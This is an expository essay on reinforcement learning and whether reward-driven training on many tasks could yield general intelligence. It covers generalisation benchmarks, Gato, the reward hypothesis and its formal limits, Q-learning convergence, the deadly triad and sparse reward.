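# Whether reward-driven learning across many tasks can produce general intelligence

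## Rewards, tasks and what general competence would mean

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. In supervised learning, every training example comes with the correct answer, whereas an RL agent receives a reward after it acts and has to discover which actions earn more. Researchers have used RL to train programs that play board games and video games or control robot arms, and they now use it on large language models too.

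Many of the well-known successes of reward-driven learning were narrow. A program that learned Go, for example, could play only Go. It is an open question whether the same kind of training on many varied tasks produces an agent that is also competent at tasks it never trained on, and whether that competence could grow into something worth calling general intelligence. The answer depends largely on what counts as a task, what counts as a new task, and where the agent's knowledge came from.

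### The loop of observation, action and reward

At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. The environment is everything outside the part that makes decisions, so it includes a robot's own arm. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. In current systems it is usually a neural network, and learning mostly means adjusting that network's weights.

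Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates the definitions with a "grid world" of five squares in a column. The agent starts in one of the three inner squares and can move up or down. An episode, meaning one run of the task, ends when the agent enters the top or bottom square. Entering the bottom square brings a reward of 1, and every other move brings 0.

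Suppose the agent starts just below the top and moves down three times. Its rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The return is the sum of the rewards over the run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, this run has a return of 0.81. An agent that moved back up once and needed five moves would get 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The agent's objective is to maximize expected return, so a good policy will often pass up a reward now for a larger one later.

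The table gives the return to expect from each move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards.

| Square | Move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper | down | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Middle | up | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Middle | down | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Lower | up | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Lower | down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At γ = 0 the agent considers only the reward from its next move, so in two of the three squares it has no reason to prefer either direction. At γ = 1 it has no reason to hurry, because a detour doesn't reduce its total reward. Only with the discount in the middle column does the agent prefer the short route from every square. The discount also sets roughly how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy notes that if each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to about two seconds, which is a short horizon for an agent that has to plan.

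The numbers in the table are values. A value function gives the expected return from a state, or from an action in a state, under a particular policy. At γ = 0.9, the middle square has a value of 0.90 under the best policy and about 0.38 under a policy that flips a fair coin at every step. Researchers call an estimate of the value function a critic when the agent learns it alongside its policy.

The agent has to estimate the values in the table from its own runs, or adjust its policy directly. With this reward, it can't learn anything until it has reached the bottom square by chance at least once. With five squares that happens almost immediately, but if the only reward came after a thousand correct moves in a row, it might never happen. This problem, called sparse reward, is a large part of what makes RL hard in practice.

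The column is also easier than most environments because it shows the agent exactly where it is. An agent in a maze may see only the corridor ahead, and many corridors look alike, so a good policy for the maze needs some memory of what came before.

### One agent per task, one agent for many, and tasks held out

If the reward of 1 moves from the bottom square to the top, the best policy reverses, even though the squares and the moves stay the same. A task is therefore an environment together with a reward that defines success in it. Murphy distinguishes multi-goal learning, where only the target changes, from multi-task learning, where the environment's response to actions can also change. Experiments often use procedurally generated games, which build a new random level for each episode, so the agent faces many related tasks drawn from one distribution.

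A report that "one system" has mastered many games can mean that a single trained network plays them all, or that the same learning algorithm trained a separate network for each. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, is of the second kind. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same method produced one set of abilities in Go and a different set in chess. Each game had its own network, and the one trained for chess was no use at Go. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) observes that this was by far the more common arrangement in RL, with researchers keeping the network design and settings fixed across tasks and learning fresh weights for each. Such results are useful evidence that the training method is general, but they don't show that any of the trained agents is.

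Training one set of weights on many tasks is a harder test. Practice on one task may improve performance on another (positive transfer) or worsen it (interference). But if every test task was also a training task, the network could score well by storing many separate skills.

To measure how well an agent handles new tasks, researchers have to hold some tasks out of training. Reinforcement learning researchers were slow to do this. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that the field's popular benchmarks tested agents in exactly the environment they had trained in, which would be considered a mistake in supervised learning. Many of the resulting policies did badly when the environment changed slightly, and often failed when only the random seed that set the starting conditions changed.

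Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated games from OpenAI, is used to measure how well agents generalise. In the standard protocol, an agent trains on a fixed set of 200 levels of a game and is tested on the full range of levels. The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test performance. Researchers have to read it together with the score, because an agent that plays at random on both sets of levels has a gap of zero.

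Tasks can be new to different degrees. A fresh Procgen level comes from the same generator as the training levels, whereas a task from a different distribution can differ from training in several ways. In Kirk and colleagues' block-stacking example, an agent might face familiar blocks in a new arrangement, a taller stack than any in training, or blocks of a new colour. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. They also suspect that nothing improves generalisation in every setting, since a bias that helps in some could hurt in others. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) states that generalising from only a few training settings is impossible without enough structure and prior information. So when an agent succeeds on a held-out task, it is fair to ask what connects that task to the agent's training or prior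 information.

### Three meanings of general competence

Silver and colleagues describe general intelligence as the ability to "flexibly achieve a variety of goals in different contexts". As a description this seems fine, but it is too loose to test. In experiments it tends to turn into one of the following:

1. Breadth over trained tasks. A single agent with a single set of weights performs well on many tasks, all of which were in its training set.
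2. Success on new tasks without further training, which researchers call zero-shot generalisation. The agent meets a held-out task and has to perform with the weights it has.
3. Fast learning of new tasks. The agent may do poorly at first, but needs far less experience than an untrained one to become good.

Training aimed directly at fast learning is called meta-learning. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as two nested loops. The inner loop is a learning procedure that adapts to one task, drawn from the task distribution, over a short "lifetime". The outer loop repeats this on different tasks and changes the inner procedure so that it produces better policies. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), an influential early paper, gives the example of an agent that has practised on many mazes and learns to reliably reach the exit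 of a new one after only a few tries.

Fast learning is not a weaker version of zero-shot success, because some tasks can't be solved reliably on the first attempt. If a coin toss decides whether the reward sits at the top or the bottom of the earlier column of squares, and the agent can't see which, no policy can do better than even odds on the first episode. An agent that remembers the outcome will be right from the second episode on. In many real tasks too, the agent can't get the information it needs to succeed until it has tried something.

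The border between the two is also less clear than the list suggests. A policy with memory can adjust to a new task while it acts, without changing its weights, and whether that counts as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. Kirk and colleagues set the border by allowing no training in the test environments and no data from them beforehand, which rules out many meta-learning methods. To make results comparable, researchers need to report how much experience of the new task the agent had and what kind, because five attempts with a reward at the end give it different information from five expert demonstrations.

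### Reward, imitation and the case of Gato

An agent can also learn from demonstrations, through imitation learning. In the simplest form, behavioural cloning, the agent is trained to reproduce a teacher's actions. If the teacher wanders up and down the column before reaching the bottom, the agent will learn to wander too. An agent that learns from reward can discover the direct route even if nobody has ever shown it, but it has to search for the reward first, which an imitator does not need to do.

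This distinction matters most for Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, because Gato looks so much like an answer to the main question. It was a single network with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks, that played Atari games, captioned images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. In 2025, *Making Universal Policies Universal* still described it as the policy trained on the most diverse set of sequential decision tasks.

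Gato learned by imitation. Reed and colleagues converted text, images, joint torques and button presses into a single sequence of tokens, the small units a language model works with, and trained the network to predict the next piece of text or the next recorded action. They describe the training as "purely supervised", and its objective did not include reward. Reward did influence the training data, because the recorded actions in the simulated tasks came from specialist agents trained through RL. The team also found it effective to keep only episodes with at least 80% of the specialist's return.

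As a demonstration of breadth, the result was real but uneven. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the specialist, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, though the specialists it had copied were still better. A separate version trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 of 51 games, and on the other seven the teachers had been below human level as well. That is roughly what one would expect from a good copy. (The teacher is not a strict ceiling, however. After extra training on 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of block stacking, Gato did somewhat better than the expert that had supplied them.)

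The evidence was thinner for new tasks. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of training. They wanted to prompt Gato with a demonstration of each task, but the demonstrations were too long for its memory of 1,024 tokens. Instead, they trained a smaller version of the network further on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. Earlier training on all the data gave the best results for balancing a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly task. Earlier training on the same family of environments alone was enough for a navigation task. Earlier training did not help with Atari boxing, where a network that started from random weights seemed to do better.

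Gato's most striking success was in stacking blocks with a real robot. Its original training demonstrations all showed red blocks being stacked on blue ones. After training on 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained only on those demonstrations.

This is decent evidence that one network can learn many skills, and some evidence that it can learn related ones quickly from examples. But it provides no evidence about whether training on reward would have produced the same range of skills. Reed and colleagues say that such a network could in principle be trained with RL, which is plausible, but they did not try it.

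### Training from scratch and training a base model

What an agent knows before it starts learning from reward matters. An agent trained from scratch begins with random weights, so its later abilities come from its interaction with the environment and whatever its designers built in. The alternative is to apply RL to a base model, a network already trained on a large body of existing data such as text and images. *Making Universal Policies Universal* gives the amount of computing needed to train from scratch as one reason for the turn to pretrained models.

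The Generalist Embodied Agent (GEA) combines RL with other kinds of training. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes taking a pretrained model that handles text and images, training it to imitate successful runs in robot manipulation, games, navigation and the control of software interfaces, and only then applying RL in a subset of those domains. In one simulated task, in which a mobile robot has to pick up an object, GEA succeeded 83% of the time in scenes it had not seen before, outperforming a policy that had learned through RL with direct access to the simulator's true state. *OmniActor* (2025) lists GEA among several newer generalist agents, including NaviMaster, which applies RL to software interfaces and physical navigation together.

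The 83% is a success in new surroundings, but it isn't enough to establish how much reward contributed. The base model, the demonstrations and the RL stage could each have supplied what the new scenes required. Testing the same model before and after the RL stage would show how much that stage added. The same problem is more severe with language models.

### Three separate claims

People who say that reward can lead to general intelligence may mean any of three claims. The first is that goals can be expressed as a numerical reward. This is the reward hypothesis of the RL researcher Richard Sutton. The second is that maximising reward in a sufficiently rich world requires intelligence, because an agent without abilities such as perception, memory and planning would get little reward there. This is the core of the reward-is-enough hypothesis of Silver and colleagues, who distinguish it from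 Sutton's in a footnote. The third is that a learning algorithm will actually find this intelligent behaviour with the data and computing power people can give it.

The column of squares satisfies the first claim but doesn't support the second, because "always go down" earns the maximum reward and takes no intelligence. A world could also satisfy the first two claims but make the third false, if its rewards were so rare that no learner ever found one. Silver and colleagues present the claim about training as a conjecture. They offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they accept that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

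## Which goals a reward can express

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, holds that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the total reward an agent can expect, where the reward is a scalar, or single number. The hypothesis now appears in the standard RL textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines the hypothesis that every goal amounts to maximising some reward with McCarthy's definition of intelligence. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, defines intelligence in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If the hypothesis is true, a program that could maximise any reward in any environment could achieve any goal that the environment permits. By McCarthy's definition, it would have everything that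 intelligence requires, so solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

"Solving RL" is a very demanding condition here, and McCarthy's definition of intelligence is less firm than the argument requires. He offered it to lay readers and added that researchers could not yet characterise in general which computational procedures they wanted to call intelligent. But mathematicians can examine the first premise, that every goal amounts to maximising some reward, and they have made good progress on it.

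### Five conditions on a goal

Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what counts as a goal. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a preference over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did. Because chance usually affects which history occurs, the preference also has to cover gambles between histories. The environment limits which histories can happen but is not part of the goal.

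"Settling the Reward Hypothesis" proves that a step-by-step reward with a discount can reproduce a preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms. Four of them come from the theory of choice under uncertainty that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s.

Completeness means that for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone offered an apple or a banana may want the apple, want the banana or not mind which, but they can't have no view at all. Transitivity means that someone who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to driving also prefers the train to driving, which rules out cycles.

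Independence is less obvious. Suppose a person prefers an apple to a banana and has to choose between two coin tosses. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to choose the toss with the apple, because the tosses differ only in the fruit.

Continuity requires a break-even point. Most people prefer ten euros to nothing, and nothing to a fatal accident, yet they will cross a road to pick up a ten-euro note. They accept a tiny chance of the accident but would refuse to cross if the chance were high enough. Someone who refused to cross at any risk above zero would violate continuity.

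The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new in this paper and concerns time. Take an event t, say an hour on a train, followed by either a good concert A or a dull one B. The axiom requires that the strength of the person's preference for A over B after the train ride is a fixed multiple of its strength without the ride. If u stands for how much the person values a history, then

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

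The multiplier γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the event, but not on what comes afterwards. When γ(t) = 1, the person doesn't care which concert the train ride delays. A coin toss between "train, then good concert" and "dull concert now" is as good to them as one between "train, then dull concert" and "good concert now". At lower values, whatever follows the event matters less, but an event can never reverse the person's preferences about what follows it. Someone who prefers pasta to soup for dinner, unless they had pasta for lunch, violates this axiom.

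### Why the four older axioms are not enough

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that their four axioms hold exactly when some utility function u gives each outcome a number and the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If the outcomes are histories, a reward follows immediately. Define the reward for event t after history h as the change in utility that t brings:

r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h).

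When these rewards are summed over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the history's utility (taking the utility of the empty history as zero). So the four axioms are sufficient for the reward hypothesis if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far.

But such a reward is hard to use. The same dinner earns the pasta lover a high reward after one lunch and a low reward after another. Over a long life, computing the next reward could require a perfect memory of everything that came before, which Bowling and colleagues note may be beyond any bounded agent or observer.

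Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence. In the equation for the train ride, let B be "nothing further happens", with a utility of zero, and write r(t) for the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A).

Applying it again to the first event of A, then to each event after that, gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + … This is the return from the column of squares, except that the discount can now vary from event to event. Each reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the latest event.

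The theorem also provides a method for recovering the reward from someone's preferences. The method compares how much each event is worth when it happens once and when it happens twice in a row. If an event is worth 2 on its own and 3 when it happens twice, the second occurrence counted for half as much, so the discount after that event is 0.5. Bowling and colleagues have published a version of the theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The mathematics therefore seems secure, and any remaining dispute has to be about whether real goals satisfy the axioms.

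### A simple wish that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from the desired behaviour. They imagine a designer, Alice, who knows which policies she would accept from a learning agent, Bob. They prove that she can't always find a Markov reward that gives the acceptable policies higher values than all the others, and a very small example shows why.

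Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of what it does, and in each room it presses a red or a blue button. Alice wants it to press the same colour in both rooms, and either colour is fine. Call red action 1 and blue action 2, and let V₁₂ be the value of pressing red in the first room and blue in the second. So Alice wants V₁₁ and V₂₂ both to be higher than V₁₂ and V₂₁.

The buttons have no effect on where the agent goes, so it visits each room at the same times under every policy. The value of a policy is therefore a sum of two separate parts, one per room:

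Vᵢⱼ = w₁r₁(i) + w₂r₂(j).

Here r₁(i) is the reward for pressing button i in the first room, and w₁ is the number of visits to that room, with later visits discounted. The second room works the same way. Now add the two wanted policies together, and then the two unwanted ones. Both sums contain each of the four possible rewards exactly once, with the same weights, so

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁.

If both values on the left were higher than both values on the right, the sums could not be equal. So no choice of rewards gives Alice what she wants. The table shows three attempts, with a discount of 0.9 and the agent starting in the first room.

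| Reward | Red, red | Blue, blue | Red, blue | Blue, red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for red in either room | 10 | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 1 for red in the first room and for blue in the second | 5.26 | 4.74 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 for any press | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If Alice rewards red everywhere, one of her acceptable policies earns the most reward and the other earns the least. If she rewards both colours equally, she cannot penalise a mismatch.

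In Abel and colleagues' version, the agent has to press different buttons in the two rooms, which is the same problem with the labels swapped in one room. They show that the problem remains even if the discount is changed or the buttons affect where the agent goes. In their larger example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

The wish fails, like the pasta lover's, because an early event reverses the order of later options. Red is the better choice in the second room if the agent pressed red in the first, and the worse choice if it pressed blue. If a light in the second room showed which button the agent had just pressed, Alice could give a reward of 1 for a match. The obstacle is therefore that the reward depends only on the latest step, and a single number would be enough if the state included the earlier press.

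Another of their examples seems less worrying. Alice might require the agent to take a particular action in a room it never enters. Two policies that differ only in that room produce identical histories, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues respond that a preference between identical histories isn't a goal in their sense, which seems right.

To see how often such failures occur, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. For each set, they ran an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the policies in a set differed more from one another. These rates are weak evidence about the goals people actually have,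 since nobody chooses goals by drawing policies at random, but they do suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived cases.

Abel and colleagues prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments, while no single reward works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may then be unable to write the reward. This result matters for training a general agent across many tasks, but it depends on defining the task as a list of acceptable policies. If the goal is instead a preference over histories that satisfies the five axioms, the same reward and discount work in every environment, because the goal is defined independently of the environment.

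### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents with conflicting objectives need a vector of rewards, with a separate number for each objective. For example, a taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and an animal has to deal with hunger, thirst and pain. Vamplew and colleagues were responding to *Reward is enough*, in which Silver and colleagues had already argued that a scalar, or single number, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. Silver and colleagues regarded multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and expected a solution to the general problem to cover it. Vamplew and colleagues reply that the scalar is the special case, since it is a vector with one entry.

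Weighted combinations of goals cannot express every preference. Suppose a commuter scores three routes for speed and comfort. The first gets 10 and 0, the second gets 0 and 10, and the third gets 4 and 4. A commuter who judges each route by its lower score will choose the third, but no weighted average ranks it first. Whatever the weights, the third route averages 4 and at least one of the others averages 5 or more.

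A scalar reward can still express this preference, even though a weighted average of speed and comfort can't. If the reward at the end of the trip equals the lower of the two scores, the balanced route ranks first. This again requires memory, because if speed and comfort build up over many steps, the agent's state has to include the running totals.

The argument from biology seems to have a similar weakness. Vamplew and colleagues contend that pain, which needs an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait for hours or days, could not be combined into one signal. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) criticize scalar reward as an account of biological goals, but they accept that a fixed function can merge many drives into one number. The state can include any circumstances that change the priorities among those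 drives.

They argue that a goal with a limit in it, such as gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget, is hard to express as a single number. A courier who wants to deliver quickly but may spend no more than €10 per trip on average has this kind of goal.

| Way of travelling | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi | €15 | 10 |
| Bus | €5 | 4 |
| Walking | €0 | 0 |

If the courier must use either the taxi or the bus for every trip, the bus is better because the taxi exceeds the budget. Suppose instead that the courier walks on half of all trips. Taking the taxi on the other half keeps the average cost within budget, at €7.50, and gives an average benefit of 5, compared with only 2 for the bus. Mixing walking into both options has reversed the preference, which violates independence. The courier's best plan is to toss a coin between taxi and bus before each trip, for an average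 cost of exactly €10 and an average benefit of 7. No scalar reward can make that coin toss strictly better than both the taxi and the bus, because its expected reward is the average of theirs.

Bowling and colleagues accept this and use a similar example to show that constraints can violate both independence and continuity. Skalse and Abate prove in *The Reward Hypothesis is False* that no scalar Markov reward can express certain multi-objective, risk-averse and "modal" tasks. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that some wishes violate the axioms, but they differ over whether to call those wishes goals. The courier has a goal in the ordinary sense of the word. The reward hypothesis therefore seems to be false as a claim about all goals and Markov rewards, though it is a theorem for goals that satisfy the five axioms.

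Safety provides another exception. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an agent for which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than every safe alternative. This violates continuity, because there is no break-even risk. An older theorem by Melvin Hausner shows that without continuity, but with the other three classical axioms, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order, like the letters of words in a dictionary. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* extends this result to step-by-step rewards. With a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough, and the agent uses the ordinary return only to choose between equally safe options.

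This goal is so strict that a household robot following it would never leave its charger if moving carried an additional one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. People accept small risks when they cross a road for ten euros, and most designers probably wouldn't want a robot to refuse all such risks. They often mean something closer to a very large penalty for disaster, which a scalar reward can express. For any finite list of policies in one environment, a large enough penalty gives the same ranking as the strict goal, although no single penalty is large enough for all environments.

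The best argument for vector rewards may concern how quickly an agent can adapt rather than which goals a reward can express. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that receives separate rewards can learn about each of them, including those that matter little at the moment, so it can adapt almost at once if its priorities change. An agent that has received only the combined reward has no record of what each objective contributed. Separate rewards could therefore be a real advantage on new tasks, at least when those tasks reweight familiar objectives.

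### Values without a common currency

All of these arguments assume that the person knows which of two outcomes they prefer. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) question this in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. The three dogmas are the field's focus on environments rather than agents, its treatment of learning as the search for a final solution, and the reward hypothesis, though they say the last doesn't really deserve the name. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who has written about values that may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length. Similarly, there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, yet a reward function has to assign a number to both.

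Indifference doesn't solve the problem. If someone were exactly indifferent between the walk and the breakfast, adding a glass of fresh juice should make them prefer the breakfast. Many people would still be undecided, which suggests that they had no ranking to begin with. Silver and colleagues' weighted combination doesn't help either, because the weights it needs are missing.

For someone building an agent, this may matter less than it first appears, because the agent has to do something and a designer can often find a reward that respects every comparison she is willing to make. But that reward also ranks the options she was unwilling to compare, so the agent will act on trade-offs that nobody endorsed. *Three Dogmas* recommends only that researchers know what the five axioms exclude and be open to other ways of describing goals.

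Abel and Ho (2026) compare several of these alternatives in *The syntax and semantics of goals*. They list constraints, ranked objectives, risk-sensitive objectives and temporal logic (formulas that can state, for instance, that one thing must happen before another) as more expressive than Markov reward. They say much of Markov reward's appeal is computational, because it works well with dynamic programming, a family of methods that calculate the value of a long course of action from the values of shorter ones.

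### The same goal, easy or hard to learn

These theorems don't address learning. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable reward exists, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside the effect of rewards on the learning process. An agent's goal could satisfy all five axioms even if the agent had no realistic chance of achieving it.

An agent might receive a reward of 1 for opening a lock with twenty wheels of ten digits each. This reward expresses the goal perfectly, but it is extremely sparse because only one of the 10²⁰ combinations earns it. The agent could also earn a small reward whenever a wheel reaches its correct digit, and lose the same amount whenever a wheel leaves it. The best final behaviour would still be to open the lock, but an agent that tries one wheel at a time would open it in fewer than 200 turns.

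Adding rewards for progress towards a goal, known as reward shaping, is easy to get wrong. Abel and Ho give the example of a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and rewards herself for every improvement on the previous day. Without a matching penalty for getting slower, her best strategy is to slow down and speed up again forever. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues proved what form the extra rewards must take to guarantee that the best behaviour stays the same. Essentially, the reward for progress must equal the penalty for the corresponding backsliding, adjusted for the discount on later rewards.

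The shaped reward makes the lock easy to open because its designer already knew the combination. For most goals worth pursuing, the designer doesn't have that knowledge, so the agent has to learn how to reach them from whatever rewards it happens to come across.

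## What the learning algorithms guarantee

Many RL algorithms estimate a value for each action in each state and then prefer the action with the highest estimate. The best understood is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. Sutton and Barto's textbook (2nd ed., 2018) describes it as one of the field's early breakthroughs. Q-learning is proven to find the best policy under exact, known conditions.

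### Q-learning in a table

The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. After each move the agent adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state the move led to, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one.

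Take the column of five squares again, with the reward at the bottom, γ = 0.9, α = 0.5 and every entry starting at zero. The agent moves down from the lower square, receives 1, and the episode ends. The entry for that move becomes

0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.

In the next episode, the agent moves down from the middle square to the lower one. It receives no reward, but the best entry for the lower square is now 0.5, so the entry for this move becomes

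0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225.

The correct values are 1 and 0.90, and further visits will bring the entries closer to them. The second entry rose even though the move earned nothing, because the agent used one estimate to correct another, which is called bootstrapping. In Murphy's example on the same column, with a step size of 1, every entry is correct after four episodes.

Q-learning is also off-policy, meaning the agent can learn about one policy while following another. The maximum in the formula is the estimated value of the best next move, even if the agent makes a different one. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid beside a cliff, where each ordinary move gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning found the shortest path, right along the edge, but the agent still made a random move one time in ten to explore, so it sometimes fell off. Sarsa, a related method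 that learns the value of what the agent actually does, chose a longer, safer path and earned more reward during training.

With finitely many states and actions and γ below 1, Q-learning reaches the correct values with probability 1 under two further conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state forever, and its step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the usual form of the second condition:

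Σα = ∞ and Σα² < ∞.

Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both parts. If the steps halved each time (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …), they would add up to only 1, and about 29% of an entry's starting error would remain forever. If they stayed at 0.5, an entry for an action with a random reward would never settle. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) verified the convergence of Q-learning in Lean, so the theorem is not in doubt.

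Sutton and Barto point out that any method guaranteed to find the best behaviour in general must keep trying everything forever. This is easy with three squares and two moves, but a screen of just 100 black or white pixels can show about 10³⁰ images, and the agent would have to return to each one again and again. The agents covered by RL's cleanest guarantee also can't generalise at all, because the table keeps its entries separate and experience with one image has no effect on the estimate for another that differs by a single pixel.

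### Neural networks and the deadly triad

A neural network replaces the table with weights that all the estimates share, so an update for one state changes the estimates for others. This makes generalisation possible but can also make learning unstable.

Sutton and Barto show the problem with a single weight w. Two states have estimated values of w and 2w, and the agent moves from the first to the second with no reward. If w is 10, the move seems to lead from a state worth 10 to one worth 20, so the agent raises w to increase the first estimate, which raises the second by twice as much. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and a step size of α = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 22,000. A smaller step size only slows the growth. Learning from what happens after the second state would correct the overestimate, but in off-policy training the agent may keep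 updating on the first move without ever learning from what follows.

Baird's counterexample, from 1995, is a complete environment in which this happens. It has seven states and two actions. The first action always leads to the seventh state, and the second leads to one of the other six at random. Every reward is zero, so every state has a true value of zero, and the agent could represent these values exactly by setting its eight weights to zero. The agent tries to learn the values of a policy that always takes the first action, but it takes that action only one time in seven while gathering experience.

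The estimate for each of the first six states is 2wᵢ + w₈, where wᵢ is that state's own weight, and the estimate for the seventh is w₇ + 2w₈. In the textbook's run, the seventh state starts with an estimate of 12 and the others with 3. When the agent moves from one of the six to the seventh, the higher estimate there leads it to raise w₈, which raises the seventh estimate by twice that amount. Moves from the seventh state back to itself lower the estimate only slightly, because with γ = 0.99 it is already close to its target. The weights grow without limit at any step size. This happens even if the agent updates every state at once with exact averages, so random sampling isn't the cause.

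Sutton and Barto call the combination behind such failures the deadly triad:

- function approximation, which means computing values from shared weights;
- bootstrapping;
- off-policy training.

An algorithm can avoid the instability by dropping function approximation, bootstrapping or off-policy training, but each is hard to give up. Large problems need function approximation. Without bootstrapping, the agent has to wait for complete returns and often learns more slowly. An agent with one task may be able to do without off-policy training, but an agent that learns about many goals from a single stream of experience needs it, because it can't follow the best policy for all of them at once. For example, a robot on its way to the kitchen could also be learning how to reach its charger. The triad is therefore a particular concern for agents that learn many tasks.

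Combining all three elements makes failure possible but not inevitable. DQN, a 2015 program that learned Atari games from screen images, combined them and still outperformed humans at various games. It calculated its learning targets with an older, frozen copy of the network, so that an update didn't immediately change the targets. Murphy also describes a 2024 proof that value learning with a neural network can converge even off-policy. The proof requires bounded weights in the last layer, a sufficiently wide layer before it, and normalisation that bounds the signals between the two layers.

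There has also been progress on linear Q-learning, where each estimate is a weighted sum of features. In 2018, Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent's behaviour stayed close to the policy it was learning, but nobody had analysed this theoretically. In *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) built on a 2024 result by Sean Meyn to prove that the weights end up within a bounded region if the agent mixes random actions with a suitably moderated preference for actions with high estimates. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds further convergence results and conjectures that similar exploring policies would also work. But bounded estimates can still rank the actions wrongly. Liu and colleagues note that Q-learning with a table, by contrast, reaches the optimal values.

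Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, needs no value estimates and makes the actions in a run more likely in proportion to the return that followed them. Murphy describes the policies these methods find as locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not improve them, although a very different policy might be much better.

### The cost of finding the first reward

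Sparse reward slows all of these methods, as a simpler version of the twenty-wheel lock shows. Suppose a lock has 30 switches, the agent sets each one in turn to left or right, and it receives a reward only when all 30 are correct. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and an agent that chooses at random needs that many attempts on average. Neither Q-learning nor REINFORCE learns anything before the first success, even after 100 million failures. Q-learning estimates that start at zero stay at zero, and REINFORCE multiplies each change by a return of zero.

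An agent that gets an immediate reward for each correct setting needs at most 60 trials for 30 switches and at most 120 for 60 switches. At a thousand attempts per second, an agent that gets only a single final reward would need about 12 days on average for 30 switches and about 37 million years for 60.

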